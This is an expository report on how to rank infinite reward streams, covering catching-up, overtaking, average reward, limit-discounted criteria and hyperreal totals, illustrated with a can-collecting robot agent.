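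A different oddity appears when the total is finite. Take u = (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) and delay it by one step to get (0, 1, 1/2, ...). Both streams sum to 2, but D(T) = u_T is positive at every date, so catching-up and overtaking rank the undelayed stream higher. Jonsson and Voorneveld count this against what they call overtaking, because they hold that streams with equal finite sums should be equally good. Gale's criterion does rank these two streams as equally good, because u_T tends to zero.

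The strict preference does little harm in practice because it works only as a tie-breaker. If the delay comes with any compensation, even a billionth of a unit, u_T eventually falls below that amount and the delayed stream becomes better.

Gale's criterion does not remove every such penalty. Jonsson and Voorneveld construct a stream with utility 1 at dates 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 at all other dates. Its long-run average is zero, but u_T returns to 1 infinitely often, so Gale's criterion still ranks the stream above its one-step delay. In this case, compensating the delayed stream by any amount c strictly between 0 and 1 leaves the two streams unranked.

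### Which conditions the criteria meet

Jonsson and Voorneveld check these criteria against seven conditions. The table below gives their results, using the names in this report. The last column covers a more cautious rule by Basu and Mitra, which ranks u at least as high as v only if there is a date up to which u's total is at least as large as v's and after which u is at least as good as v at every step.

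| Condition | Catching-up | Gale's criterion | Basu and Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finite Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Additivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stationarity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity: if u beats v whenever both drop to zero after date n, for all large n, then u is at least as good | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total Utility: if the differences u − v have a finite sum, the sign of that sum decides | No | Yes | No |
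| Compensation Principle: a stream's long-run average, if it has one, exactly compensates for a one-step delay | No | No | No |

The overtaking criterion, with the 2010 convention for equality, ranks streams the same way as catching-up. All of these rules therefore meet four of the five conditions from the first section and fail only completeness. Geometric discounting also meets four, but fails Finite Anonymity instead.

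Most of the case for comparing partial sums follows from conditions in this table. Finite Anonymity makes a unit of utility at one date as good as a unit at another. By Additivity, this holds whatever else the streams contain, so if two streams differ at only finitely many dates, an agent can move all the differences onto a single date. Strong Pareto then ranks the stream with more utility at that date higher, so the agent must compare such streams by ordinary addition.

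Continuity extends this to infinite streams. If u has the larger total at every late enough cut-off, then u must be at least as good when there is no cut-off. Continuity is a weaker form of a condition that Brock justified by saying that decisions about endless programmes should agree with decisions about sufficiently long finite ones. Since it requires only "at least as good", it leaves open whether a lead that shrinks to zero makes u strictly better. Catching-up and Gale's criterion differ on this, and both are consistent with Continuity.

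Without Continuity, an agent may be unable to make even easy comparisons, as Basu and Mitra's rule shows. Asheim and colleagues compare (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) with (0, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, ...). The first stream is better by one unit at the first date and then worse by 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which leaves it half a unit ahead in total. Catching-up ranks it higher, as almost anyone would. Basu and Mitra's rule cannot, because the second stream is better at every date after the first.

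### Should the two alternating streams be equal?

Catching-up ranks (1,0,1,0,...) above (0,1,0,1,...) because the first stream's running total is one unit ahead at every odd date and never behind. Several economists, including Lauwers, Fleurbaey and Michel, have objected that the two streams contain the same rewards in a slightly different order and should count as equal. Finite Anonymity does not imply that they are equal, because it covers only finitely many swaps.

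Allowing every infinite rearrangement violates Strong Pareto. Any two streams of ones and zeros are rearrangements of each other if each contains infinitely many of both, so (1,0,1,0,1,...) would rank equal to (0,0,1,0,1,...), which is the same stream without its first reward. Fixed-Step Anonymity is a compromise that allows any rearrangement within consecutive blocks of some fixed length k. With k = 2, the two rewards in each block can swap, so (1,0,1,0,...) and (0,1,0,1,...) rank equal.

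The matching comparison rule uses partial sums only at regular intervals. Under fixed-step catching-up, u is at least as good as v if, for some k, D(k), D(2k), D(3k) and so on are all at least zero. For the alternating streams, D(T) is zero at every even date, so they are equally good by this rule with k = 2. Asheim and Banerjee give axioms for rules of this type in *Fixed-step anonymous overtaking and catching-up*.

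For an agent, using a fixed step amounts to changing how often it records its rewards. If the robot logs its cans every second step, both alternating streams become (1,1,1,...), and ordinary catching-up ranks them equally. The ranking of the alternating streams thus depends on the length of a time step, which a designer may have chosen for unrelated reasons. This dependence seems a better reason to distrust catching-up's preference between the streams than the idea that they look alike.

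But Asheim and colleagues point out that treating the streams as equally good also creates a problem. Write u for (1,0,1,0,...), so that (0,1,0,1,...) is (0,u). If u and (0,u) are equally good, Stationarity lets us put a zero in front of both, so (0,u) and (0,0,u) are equally good too. By transitivity, u is then exactly as good as (0,0,u), which is (0,0,1,0,1,...). But Strong Pareto ranks u strictly higher, because it has an extra unit at the first date. An agent that keeps Strong Pareto and transitivity therefore cannot both accept Stationarity and rank the alternating streams as equal.

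At even dates, the robot's totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on if it starts alternating at once, and 1.4, 2.4, 3.4 and so on if it waits one step first. Fixed-step catching-up ranks waiting one step above both starting at once and waiting two steps, so the robot plans to wait exactly once. If it reapplies the rule at each step, counting that step as date one, it always plans to wait once more and never starts. Keeping the original date one prevents this reversal, as it did for quadratic discounting, but the robot's choice then depends on whether the date is odd or even.

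### Rearranging both streams

Partial sums depend on the order in which the agent counts the dates, so reordering infinitely many dates can reverse a ranking even when both streams are reordered in the same way. For example, swapping each odd date with the even date after it turns (1,0,1,0,...) into (0,1,0,1,...) and vice versa. Catching-up still ranks (1,0,1,0,...) higher, so the option that was better before the swap is now worse, even though at every date one option still gives 1 and the other 0.

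Asheim and colleagues give an example in which reordering both streams in the same way reverses their ranking under strict overtaking too. Let x = (3/2,0,1,0,1,0,...) and y = (0,1,0,1,0,1,...), and let D(T) be the total of x minus the total of y through date T. D(T) alternates between 1.5 and 0.5, so x is better. The reordering moves date 2 to the front, every other even date two places earlier, and every odd date two places later. The streams become (0,0,3/2,0,1,0,...) and (1,1,0,1,0,1,...). D(T) is then −1, −2, −0.5, −1.5, −0.5, −1.5, and so on. It stays negative, so y is now better.

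A ranking satisfies Permutation Invariance, which Asheim and colleagues call Strong Relative Anonymity, if reordering both streams in the same way never changes how they compare. Full anonymity also requires the comparison to stay the same when only one stream is reordered. Permutation Invariance is compatible with Strong Pareto, but the examples show that catching-up, overtaking and Gale's criterion all violate it.

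It also settles the dispute about the alternating streams, which must remain unranked. Neither can be better, because swapping neighbours would reverse the ranking. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* shows that they cannot be equal either. If they were, (0,1,0,1,...) would be better than (0,0,1,0,1,...), because (1,0,1,0,...) is. But some reordering exchanges (0,1,0,1,...) and (0,0,1,0,1,...), so each would have to be better than the other.

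Asheim and colleagues propose a rule that meets the condition, called time-invariant overtaking. It ranks u above v if u has the larger total over some finite set of dates and keeps the larger total whenever we add any finite number of further dates to that set. The order of the dates doesn't matter. This rule still ranks (2,2,2,...) above (1,1,1,...), and (1,1,1,...) above (0,1,1,...).

For the robot, however, this rule has a very serious drawback, because it cannot rank alternating against always waiting. Each search date favours alternating by 0.6 cans, and each recharge date favours waiting by 0.4. Whatever finite set of dates we begin with, we can add enough recharge dates to put waiting ahead, or enough search dates to put alternating ahead. The policies would remain unranked even if waiting brought in only a thousandth of a can per step.

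Switching to another order-free rule would not help, because *Maximal Social Welfare Relations* proves that, among streams with finitely many different values, no ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, Permutation Invariance and Quasi-Independence can compare more pairs than this one. Quasi-Independence requires that if u is at least as good as v, it remains so when both are mixed with a third stream in the same proportions.

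### When there is an order to use

Order dependence is more or less serious depending on what the entries stand for. A single agent goes through its steps in a fixed order and reaches each one after finitely many others. The T-th partial sum is what it will have collected if its run ends at T. So if u is at least as good as v by catching-up, the agent will do at least as well with u if its run ends late enough. The partial sums of a rearranged sequence don't have this meaning, so a designer has little reason to impose Permutation Invariance on one agent's rewards over time.

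The case is weaker for generations. They also follow one another, but Asheim and colleagues argue that if we treat generations equally, the order in which we count them should not matter. People within a generation have no natural order, but if there are finitely many of them and their utilities can be added, we can add up each generation's utility and then compare the totals over time. If a generation contained infinitely many people, its total might be infinite or undefined.

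The same holds for value spread over space or over many copies of an agent. If finitely many copies run at each step, the agent can total their rewards for each step and add the totals in order of time. If infinitely many copies run at once, it would have to number them before it could form partial sums. Suppose one action gives a unit of reward to every odd-numbered copy and another gives a unit to every even-numbered copy. Catching-up ranks the first action higher, but swapping the numbers 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on reverses the ranking without changing what any copy receives under either action.

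## Average reward and the limit of vanishing discounting

Catching-up leaves some simple pairs unranked because it checks every late date separately, so a stream fails the test if its running total keeps falling behind, even briefly. An agent can rank many of these pairs by averaging over dates. The simplest way is to average the rewards. A more discriminating way is to average the gap between the two streams' running totals, which gives almost the same ranking as discounting with a factor that tends to one.

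### Long-run average reward

The long-run average of a stream u is the limit, as T grows, of

(u₁ + u₂ + ... + u_T) / T.

The average-reward criterion ranks streams by their long-run average reward per step. Jonsson describes it as the most studied criterion for Markov decision processes without discounting. It gives (1,1,1,...) the value 1, (2,2,2,...) the value 2, each alternating stream the value 1/2, and (1,2,4,...) an infinite value. The can-collecting robot averages 0.5 cans per step by alternating and 0.4 by always waiting, so under this criterion it alternates.

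The problem with average reward is that it ignores every finite gain or loss, because dividing by T shrinks it to zero as T grows. The running average of (0,1,1,...) is (T − 1)/T, which tends to 1, so this stream counts as equal to (1,1,1,...). The two would still count as equal if the first stream began with a loss of a million units. The robot is therefore indifferent between alternating from today and waiting a million steps before it starts alternating. In an example of Jonsson's, an agent chooses between two ways into the same endless cycle, one of which comes with a one-off payment. Average reward lets the agent refuse the payment, however large it is.

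Infinitely many gains can leave the long-run average reward unchanged if they are rare enough. In the earlier stream, with rewards only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent collects 9 units in the first thousand steps and 19 in the first million. Its total reward is infinite, but its average is zero, the same as if it had collected nothing.

Among bounded streams that have an average, the criterion meets Finite Anonymity, Stationarity, Additivity and completeness. The condition it fails is Strong Pareto.

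### Conditions that single out the average

Nakamura gives up Strong Pareto to keep completeness and continuity. In Koopmans's argument, the same continuity condition rules out equal weights, because a tiny gain at every step would outweigh any single unit. An agent that keeps continuity must either discount later steps or ignore what happens at any one step.

Nakamura proves that, on bounded streams with a long-run average, the ranking by averages is the only complete ranking that satisfies the following five conditions.

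- A stream is better if it exceeds the other at every step by at least some fixed margin.
- Finite Anonymity holds.
- The ranking is continuous.
- Adding the same amount to both streams at a single step does not change their ranking.
- Mean Consistency: cut both streams after T steps and continue each forever at its own average so far. If u's version is at least as good as v's for every late enough T, then u is at least as good as v.

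The proof takes two streams, u and v, where u has the higher average. For every large enough T, the first T entries of u also have a higher average than the first T entries of v. The second and fourth conditions let the agent move utility between any two steps without changing a stream's value. It can therefore redistribute utility among the first T entries of v until each is lower than the matching entry of u by the same amount. The continuations also differ by that amount, so the first condition ranks u's version higher. Mean Consistency extends the result to the whole streams.

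Nakamura points out that Mean Consistency, which may appear to assume the conclusion, also allows very different rules, such as scoring a stream by its greatest lower bound. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the other conditions too.

Some bounded streams have no average. Hutter gives the example of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The running average is exactly 1/3 at the end of every run of 0s and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the runs of 1s, so it has no limit. When Nakamura applies the five conditions to all bounded streams, many complete rankings satisfy them. All of these rankings agree with the average where it exists, and they all place one stream at least as high as another whenever catching-up does.

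One of these rankings scores each stream by the lower limit of its running averages, which gives the doubling runs a score of 1/3. Swapping the ones and zeros gives a stream that also scores 1/3. Yet the two streams add up to (1,1,1,...), which scores 1, so this ranking violates full Additivity.

Requiring full Additivity leaves only linear scores that lie between the lower and upper limits of the running averages. The conditions then allow any score from 1/3 to 2/3 for the doubling runs. Nakamura's proof that such scores exist relies on the Axiom of Choice, which gives no method for computing one.

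### Averaging the lead

An agent that cares about single units can average something else. As before, let D(T) be the total of u minus the total of v over the first T steps. Under average overtaking, u is at least as good as v if

lim inf (D(1) + D(2) + ... + D(T)) / T ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

Jonsson credits this criterion to the operations researcher Arthur Veinott, who introduced it in 1966. When the agent compares (1,1,1,...) with (0,1,1,...), the lead D(T) is always 1, so its average is 1 and the first stream is better.

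The step-by-step differences between (1,0,1,0,...) and (0,1,0,1,...) form the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., and the leads are its partial sums, which alternate between 1 and 0. The running averages of the leads are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, ..., which tend to 1/2. This limit is called the Cesàro sum of the series. The Cesàro sum of a convergent series equals its ordinary sum (*The Cesaro operator*, 2022), so average overtaking agrees with ordinary addition whenever the differences have a finite sum.

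If the agent's run will end at one of the first T steps, each equally likely, then the average of D(1) to D(T) is also the agent's expected lead when the run ends.

### Letting the discount factor tend to one

Abel summation gives the same series a value by discounting it. With a discount factor γ below one, the series converges to some number S:

S = 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + ...

The terms after the first add up to −γ times the whole series S, so S = 1 − γS and therefore S = 1/(1 + γ). This is 0.526 for γ = 0.9, 0.5025 for γ = 0.99 and 0.50025 for γ = 0.999. As γ tends to one, S tends to 1/2, the Abel sum.

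The limit-discounted criterion applies this method to the difference between two streams. It ranks u at least as high as v if

lim inf [(u₁ − v₁) + γ(u₂ − v₂) + γ²(u₃ − v₃) + ...] ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962 for Markov decision processes, where it is now called 1-optimality. Jonsson and Voorneveld developed it as a criterion for comparing generations. The expression in brackets is the agent's expected lead if it has a probability 1 − γ of stopping after each step. If this lead tends to a positive number as γ tends to 1, u has the higher expected total for every sufficiently small risk of stopping.

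The agent has to subtract before it takes the limit as γ approaches 1, because the discounted total of (1,1,1,...) is 1/(1 − γ), which grows without bound. Xu (2026), in *When Can an Infinite-Stream Evaluation Support Dynamic Programming?*, proves that if a rule gives finite streams their ordinary sums and computes any stream's value from its first entry and the value of the rest, it must add the two. No such rule can give (1,1,1,...) a finite value V, because V would have to equal 1 + V.

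Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ keeps it finite as γ tends to one, but the limit is then the long-run average. The discounted totals of (1,1,1,...) and (0,1,1,...) differ by 1 for every γ, but that difference multiplied by 1 − γ tends to zero. "Discounting with γ close to one" can therefore refer to two criteria, and only the one without the factor 1 − γ gives weight to a finite gain in the limit.

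Abel summation agrees with Cesàro summation whenever the Cesàro sum exists, and it also covers some series that have no Cesàro sum. One such series is 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., Ord's example of a series with no total. The running averages of its partial sums alternate between 0 and values near 1/2, so it has no Cesàro sum. A formula in *Sums and averages* (2010) gives 1 − 2γ + 3γ² − 4γ³ + ... = 1/(1 + γ)², which approaches 1/4 as γ approaches 1, so the Abel sum is 1/4.

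Both criteria rank the first stream higher in every row below. The last column gives the limit of the average or discounted lead, in units of reward.

| Streams compared | Average reward | Lead of the first stream |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2,2,...) and (1,1,1,...) | First | Infinite |
| (1,2,4,...) and (2,2,2,...) | First | Infinite |
| (1,0,1,0,...) and (0.4,0.4,0.4,...) | First | Infinite |
| (1,1,1,...) and (0,1,1,...) | Equal | 1 |
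| (1,0,1,0,...) and (0,1,0,1,...) | Equal | 1/2 |
| (1,0,1,0,...) and (0.5,0.5,0.5,...) | Equal | 1/4 |
| (1,0,1,0,...) and (0.4,1,0,1,0,...) | Equal | 1/10 |

For streams like these, both criteria work like average reward with a tie-breaker. A higher long-run average gives an infinite lead, and if the averages are equal, the finite lead decides. (Jonsson and Voorneveld define the limit-discounted criterion only for bounded streams. In the second row, the discounted difference is already infinite for any γ of at least 1/2.)

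The first alternating stream leads the second by 1/2 because it is one unit ahead half of the time. This lead, like catching-up's ranking of the pair, depends on the order of the dates and on how often the agent records its rewards. But a log kept only every second step misses the steps at which one stream is ahead, which is a reason to trust the finer log.

### Compensation for a delay

The last row of the table compares the robot's options of alternating at once and first waiting one step for 0.4 cans, which catching-up could not rank. For any stream u and compensation c, the lead of u over (c,u) at date T is u_T − c. If u has a long-run average ū, the average lead is ū − c. Both criteria therefore rank u above (c,u) if c < ū and below it if c > ū.

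Jonsson and Voorneveld make the case of equality into a condition, the *Compensation Principle*: if u has a long-run average ū, then (ū,u) is exactly as good as u. For u = (1,0,1,0,...), the difference between u and (c,u) is (1 − c, −1, 1, −1, ...). Its discounted sum is 1/(1 + γ) − c, which tends to 1/2 − c. The two streams are equally good when c is 1/2, so

(1,0,1,0,...) is exactly as good as (1/2,1,0,1,0,...).

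Strong Pareto ranks the second of these above (0,1,0,1,...), so (1,0,1,0,...) is also better than (0,1,0,1,...). This ranking avoids the conflict that came from treating the alternating streams as equal. Delaying u once without compensation lowers its value by 1/2. Delaying it twice lowers its value by 1, which is correct because the twice-delayed stream, (0,0,1,0,1,...), is u with one unit removed.

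Jonsson and Voorneveld also explain why the compensation should be the average. Suppose u = (a,b,a,b,...) and some amount c makes (c,u) exactly as good as u. Stationarity then makes (c,c,u) as good as (c,u), and therefore as good as u. The streams (c,c,u) and u differ only at the first two steps, where the first has c and c and the second has a and b. Ordinary addition settles such comparisons, so 2c = a + b. Someone who accepts the conditions that catching-up meets can deny that any compensation is exactly right, but cannot choose an amount other than the average.

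The same reasoning covers every eventually periodic stream. With the Continuity condition that catching-up satisfies, it also covers streams whose average over any long enough stretch is close to ū. It does not cover (0,1,0,0,1,1,0,0,0,1,1,1,...), whose runs keep getting longer. That stream has an average of 1/2, and the Compensation Principle again sets the compensation for a delay at 1/2, but this value has less support here.

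Under this principle, an agent can lose value through an endless series of choices between equally good options. Suppose waiting brings the robot exactly 0.5 cans per step. With a full battery, waiting any finite number of steps and then alternating is as good as alternating at once. But if the robot waits forever, it gets (0.5,0.5,0.5,...), which is worse by 1/4 of a can. This loss is much smaller than under catching-up, where the robot could lose 0.1 cans per step forever by repeatedly waiting when the ranking left its choice open.

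### Three conditions that fix the ranking

The limit-discounted criterion satisfies every condition in the table on catching-up and Gale's criterion, including the Compensation Principle, which neither of those satisfies. Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that three of the conditions, Strong Pareto, Additivity and the Compensation Principle, determine it on a large class of pairs. Any transitive ranking of bounded streams that satisfies all three must agree with the limit-discounted criterion whenever the difference u − v has a finite sum or repeats itself from some step on.

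The main idea of the proof is to treat the leads as a stream of their own. Let s = (D(1), D(2), D(3), ...). Each lead exceeds the previous one by the latest difference, so

u − v = s − (0,s).

Comparing u with v is therefore the same, by Additivity, as comparing s with (0,s). Suppose s is bounded and has an average s̄. The Compensation Principle implies that s is exactly as good as (s̄,s). Since (s̄,s) and (0,s) differ only at the first step, Strong Pareto ranks the one with the larger first entry higher. So u is better than v if s̄ is positive, worse if it is negative and equally good if it is zero.

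The differences between (1,0,1,0,...) and the constant stream of 0.5 have partial sums s = (0.5,0,0.5,0,...), whose average s̄ is 1/4, as in the table. This average is the Cesàro sum of the differences, so it equals their Abel sum and matches the result of the limit-discounted criterion.

This argument covers differences with a finite sum, because the leads then converge, and repeating differences that average zero, because the leads then repeat too. If the differences average more than zero, the leads grow without bound, so s is no longer a bounded stream. In that case, Jonsson and Voorneveld wait until u has a large lead and from then on subtract its average gain once per period. The reduced stream never falls behind v again, so by the first case it is at least as good as v. By Strong Pareto, u is better than the reduced stream and therefore better than v.

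Jonsson reaches the same ranking without the Compensation Principle, for the streams that stationary policies generate in a finite Markov decision process. This proof assumes Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity, Additivity, Stationarity and Continuity, and catching-up satisfies all five. It also requires that the ranking compare every pair of these streams, and that if u is at least as good as v whenever u gets a bonus at the first step, however small, then u is at least as good as v without the bonus. Average overtaking is the only ranking of these streams that meets all these conditions. I find this the stronger argument for a designer, because it starts from conditions that many people already accept and adds little more than the requirement that the agent can always compare its options.

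### Agreement with catching-up

Jonsson and Voorneveld show that if u is at least as good as v under catching-up or Gale's criterion, it is also at least as good under the limit-discounted criterion. A lead that never drops below zero after some date cannot have a negative long-run average, and the discounted lead cannot tend to a value below the lower limit of the average lead. The limit-discounted criterion therefore never reverses a catching-up ranking, but it can turn a strict preference into indifference.

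Catching-up and Gale's criterion both rank the stream with rewards only at powers of two above the same stream delayed by one step. The undelayed stream's running total is higher only at the steps where it has a reward, and the share of such steps shrinks to zero. Its discounted lead is 0.054 for γ = 0.99 and 0.0086 for γ = 0.999, and tends to zero as γ approaches 1, so the limit-discounted criterion ranks the two streams as equally good. This tie seems reasonable for an agent that doesn't know when its run will end, since the two streams have the same total at almost every late stopping date.

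### A pair that remains unranked

The criterion is still incomplete. Jonsson and Voorneveld compare a single payment of r at the first step with a stream u whose running total is 0 from step k! until just before step 2k!, for every whole number k, and 1 at all other steps. In u, the agent gains a unit at step 4 and loses it at step 6, gains one at step 12 and loses it at step 24, gains one at step 48 and loses it at step 120, and so on.

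As γ tends to one, the discounted value of u keeps swinging between about 3/4 and about 1. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) proves these bounds. The total is 0 from date k! to date 2k!, and discounting gives these dates a share x − x² of the weight, where x is about γ to the power k!. This share reaches its maximum of 1/4 when x is 1/2. The other stretches with a total of 0 are so much earlier or later that their weight is negligible at that γ, so the value falls to about 3/4. For some other values of γ close to one, almost all the weight falls on dates when the total is 1, so the value is close to 1.

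The limit-discounted criterion therefore ranks u above the single payment if r is at most 3/4, ranks it below if r is at least 1, and leaves the pair unranked for r in between. Average overtaking leaves the pair unranked over a wider range, from 1/2 to 1, because half of the dates before 2k! lie in the latest stretch of zeros.

No stationary policy in a finite Markov decision process produces such a stream. But an agent with a clock and three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1, could produce it by following a timetable, even in an environment with only one state.

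### Is this still discounting?

A commenter on *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a blog post about the limit-discounted criterion, objected that the criterion is ordinary exponential discounting, so an agent using it would have an effective horizon and could prefer a stream that is slightly better before the horizon and far worse at every later step. The blogger replied, after a correction from Jonsson, that the objection holds for a fixed discount factor but not in the limit.

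The reply is right because it matters whether the agent fixes γ before or after the pair of streams it is comparing. An ordinary discounter fixes γ first, so there are always pairs whose important differences lie too far ahead to get much weight. Under the limit-discounted criterion, the agent takes the pair first and then raises γ towards one, so each date eventually gets nearly full weight.

In the earlier example, an agent can give up a million units now for an extra thousandth of a unit at every later step. The discounted gain is 0.001 × γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds a million for every γ within about a billionth of 1, so the limit-discounted criterion favours the sacrifice. An agent with γ = 0.99 would refuse it, because it values the whole future gain at about 0.1 units. The limit-discounted criterion thus avoids the dictatorship of the present, since there is no date after which changes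 stop mattering.

The objection does apply to a programmer who approximates the criterion with one large value of γ, because no single γ below one is large enough for every pair of streams. For the robot's choice between alternating and always waiting, any γ above 2/3 gives the same answer as the limit. The million-unit sacrifice requires a γ of about 0.999999999, and a larger sacrifice or a smaller gain would require a γ even closer to one.

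## Hyperreal sums: giving infinite totals exact sizes

Overtaking, catching-up and the limit-discounted criterion compare streams in pairs, without giving any single stream a value. Plain addition gives each stream a value, but all infinite totals come out equal. The hyperreal numbers include infinite quantities of different sizes, and ordinary arithmetic works on all of them. With hyperreal totals, an agent can value (2,2,2,...) at exactly twice (1,1,1,...), and (0,1,1,...) at exactly one unit less than (1,1,1,...).

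### Building infinite numbers from sequences

A real number such as π can be defined by a sequence of fractions that get closer and closer to it. A hyperreal number is defined by a sequence of real numbers, which need not approach anything. The sequence (5,5,5,...) represents the ordinary number 5, and (1,2,3,...) represents an infinite number, ω (omega). Arithmetic works position by position. Adding (1,2,3,...) to itself gives (2,4,6,...), which is 2ω, and dividing 1 by it gives (1,1/2,1/3,...), which is 1/ω. The number 1/ω is an infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

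Different sequences can represent the same hyperreal, just as 1/2 and 2/4 represent the same number. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if their entries agree at a "large" set of positions, and one hyperreal is greater than another if its sequence has greater entries at a large set of positions. A set that leaves out only finitely many positions always counts as large, so changing the first thousand entries of a sequence doesn't change the hyperreal it represents.

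That rule does not settle (1,0,1,0,...), which is 1 at the odd positions and 0 at the even ones. Arithmetic forces a decision, because (1,0,1,0,...) times (0,1,0,1,...) is (0,0,0,...), and a product is zero only if one of its factors is. Either the odd positions count as large and the first sequence equals 1, or the even positions do and it equals 0. A free ultrafilter makes this decision for every set of positions at once, subject to four rules:

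- A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large.
- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.
- A set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.

The proof that free ultrafilters exist relies on the Axiom of Choice and gives no way to write one down.

By the transfer principle, every first-order statement that is true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals. (A first-order statement can refer to all numbers or to some number, but not to sets of numbers.) Addition therefore works in any order, every number except zero has a reciprocal, and x + 1 is greater than x even when x is infinite. Among the reals, adding 1 to itself enough times exceeds any given number, but this does not carry over to the hyperreals, where no finite number of ones adds up to ω. As Bostrom notes, ruling out a number like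 ω would take an infinitely long statement, so the transfer principle does not apply.

### A stream's value is the class of its partial sums

Bostrom shows that reading a stream directly as a hyperreal, the most obvious way to use these numbers, would again make the agent indifferent to finite gains. The streams (1,1,1,...) and (1,3,1,1,...), for example, represent the same hyperreal because they differ at only one position.

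The solution is to use the sequence of partial sums. If a formula gives the partial sum after T steps, replacing T with ω gives the stream's value. For (1,3,1,1,...), the partial sums are 1, 4, 5, 6 and so on, which is T + 2 from the second step onwards, so the stream is worth ω + 2. *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (Pivato 2008) developed this method for economic policy, and Bostrom and Ord use it as well.

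| Stream | Hyperreal value | Lead over (1,1,1,...) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,...) | ω | 0 |
| (2,2,2,...) | 2ω | ω |
| (0,1,1,...) | ω − 1 | −1 |
| (1,0,1,0,...) | ω/2, rounded up | minus ω/2, rounded down |
| (0,1,0,1,...) | ω/2, rounded down | minus ω/2, rounded up |
| (1,2,4,...) | 2 to the power ω, minus 1 | 2 to the power ω, minus ω, minus 1 |

Raising one entry by c raises every partial sum from that point on by c, so the hyperreal sum also rises by c. Strong Pareto follows from this, and so does Finite Anonymity, because a unit adds the same amount wherever it falls. Additivity holds because partial sums add position by position. The ranking is complete once the designer has chosen an ultrafilter. Pivato's version covers every stream, including those that grow exponentially. It avoids both Chichilnisky's dictatorship of the present and a dictatorship of the future, in which only the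 distant future matters. Average reward is a dictatorship of the future because changing finitely many entries never affects it.

A hyperreal average can distinguish streams that have the same ordinary average. The total of (0,1,1,...) divided by ω is 1 − 1/ω, which is infinitesimally less than 1, the average of (1,1,1,...).

Delaying a stream u by putting a zero in front of it lowers its T-th partial sum by u's T-th entry, so (1,1,1,...) loses one unit, (1,2,3,...) loses ω units and (1,2,4,...) loses about half its value. Ord accepts the loss of ω units because subtracting one unit from every entry of (1,2,3,...) also gives (0,1,2,...). Any rule that satisfies Strong Pareto must count that subtraction as a loss.

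When a series converges, its hyperreal total differs from its ordinary sum by at most an infinitesimal. The total of (1,1/2,1/4,...) falls short of 2 by 2/2^ω, and delaying the stream by one step doubles this shortfall. An agent that considers such differences meaningless can round each finite total to the nearest real number.

*Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products* (Pivato, 2011) gives a more general reason to use an extended number system. A ranking is separable if entries on which two options agree don't affect how they compare. If a separable ranking also treats all positions alike, sums of utilities can represent its comparisons between options that differ at finitely many positions, though these utilities need not be real numbers. With a weak continuity condition, a "hypersum" of the utility differences represents the whole ranking.

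### Infinite totals smaller than any fraction of ω

Suppose an agent receives one unit at each square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and nothing at other steps. After a million steps it has 1,000 units, and after T steps it has the square root of T, rounded down. The stream is therefore worth √ω, rounded down. This total is infinite but smaller than a millionth of ω, because √T is less than T/1,000,000 for every T above a trillion. By the same reasoning, it is smaller than any other positive fraction of ω.

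Ord calls such totals lesser infinities. The earlier stream with rewards only at powers of two is worth log₂ ω, rounded down, which is much smaller than √ω. Under average reward, both streams are worth the same as no reward at all. Hyperreal totals distinguish them, and also distinguish ω^0.3, ω^0.31 and the infinitely many sizes in between.

### Totals that depend on the ultrafilter

The value of (1,0,1,0,...) is ω/2, rounded up. By the transfer principle, ω is either even or odd, as every whole number is. If the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, ω is odd and the stream is worth (ω + 1)/2. Otherwise, ω is even and the stream is worth ω/2.

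The ambiguity can be much larger than half a unit. The partial sums of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are (T + 1)/2 when T is odd and −T/2 when T is even. Its total is therefore (ω + 1)/2 if ω is odd and −ω/2 if ω is even, so whether the stream is infinitely good or infinitely bad depends on the ultrafilter. In Bostrom's example, (1,−2,1,1,−2,1,...), the partial sums repeat 1, −1, 0, so the stream can be better than, worse than or exactly as good as an endless run of zeros, depending on the ultrafilter.

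Ord considers three responses. The most cautious is to leave a total undefined if it depends on the ultrafilter. The boldest is to pick one ultrafilter and accept the totals it gives, although nobody can specify which one they have picked. Ord prefers a middle course, asserting only what holds on every ultrafilter. For example, the sign of S = 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... depends on the ultrafilter, but on every ultrafilter S is infinite and its absolute value is less than ω. Adding seven units at one step also raises S by exactly seven on every ultrafilter, so an agent can know what an improvement is worth without knowing the total.

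Ord also mentions that averaging over all ultrafilters might remove the ambiguity. If half of them make ω odd and half make it even, the average of the two totals for S is 1/4, which is also S's Abel sum. But such an average is hard to define, and Ord leaves the idea as a suggestion.

### The order that holds on every ultrafilter

An agent that takes the middle course ranks u above v only if u has the higher total on every free ultrafilter. This rule is equivalent to the overtaking criterion. As before, let D(T) be u's partial sum minus v's. If D(T) is positive from some date on, it is positive at all but finitely many dates. The set of those dates is large under every free ultrafilter, so u has the higher total on all of them. If D(T) is zero or negative at infinitely many dates, however rare, the set of those dates is large under some free ultrafilter, and u's total is not higher on that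 ultrafilter.

The same reasoning covers the other two criteria. If u's total is at least as high as v's on every ultrafilter, then u is at least as good as v by catching-up. Gale's criterion uses the same test but ignores infinitesimal deficits. This also explains why catching-up and overtaking disagree about the alternating streams. The total of (1,0,1,0,...) is never below that of (0,1,0,1,...), but it is higher only if ω is odd.

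So the middle course adds no new rankings, and the can-collecting robot still cannot decide whether to start alternating now or wait one step for 0.4 cans. Ord agrees that someone who only wants to rank streams will probably find the overtaking criterion simpler.

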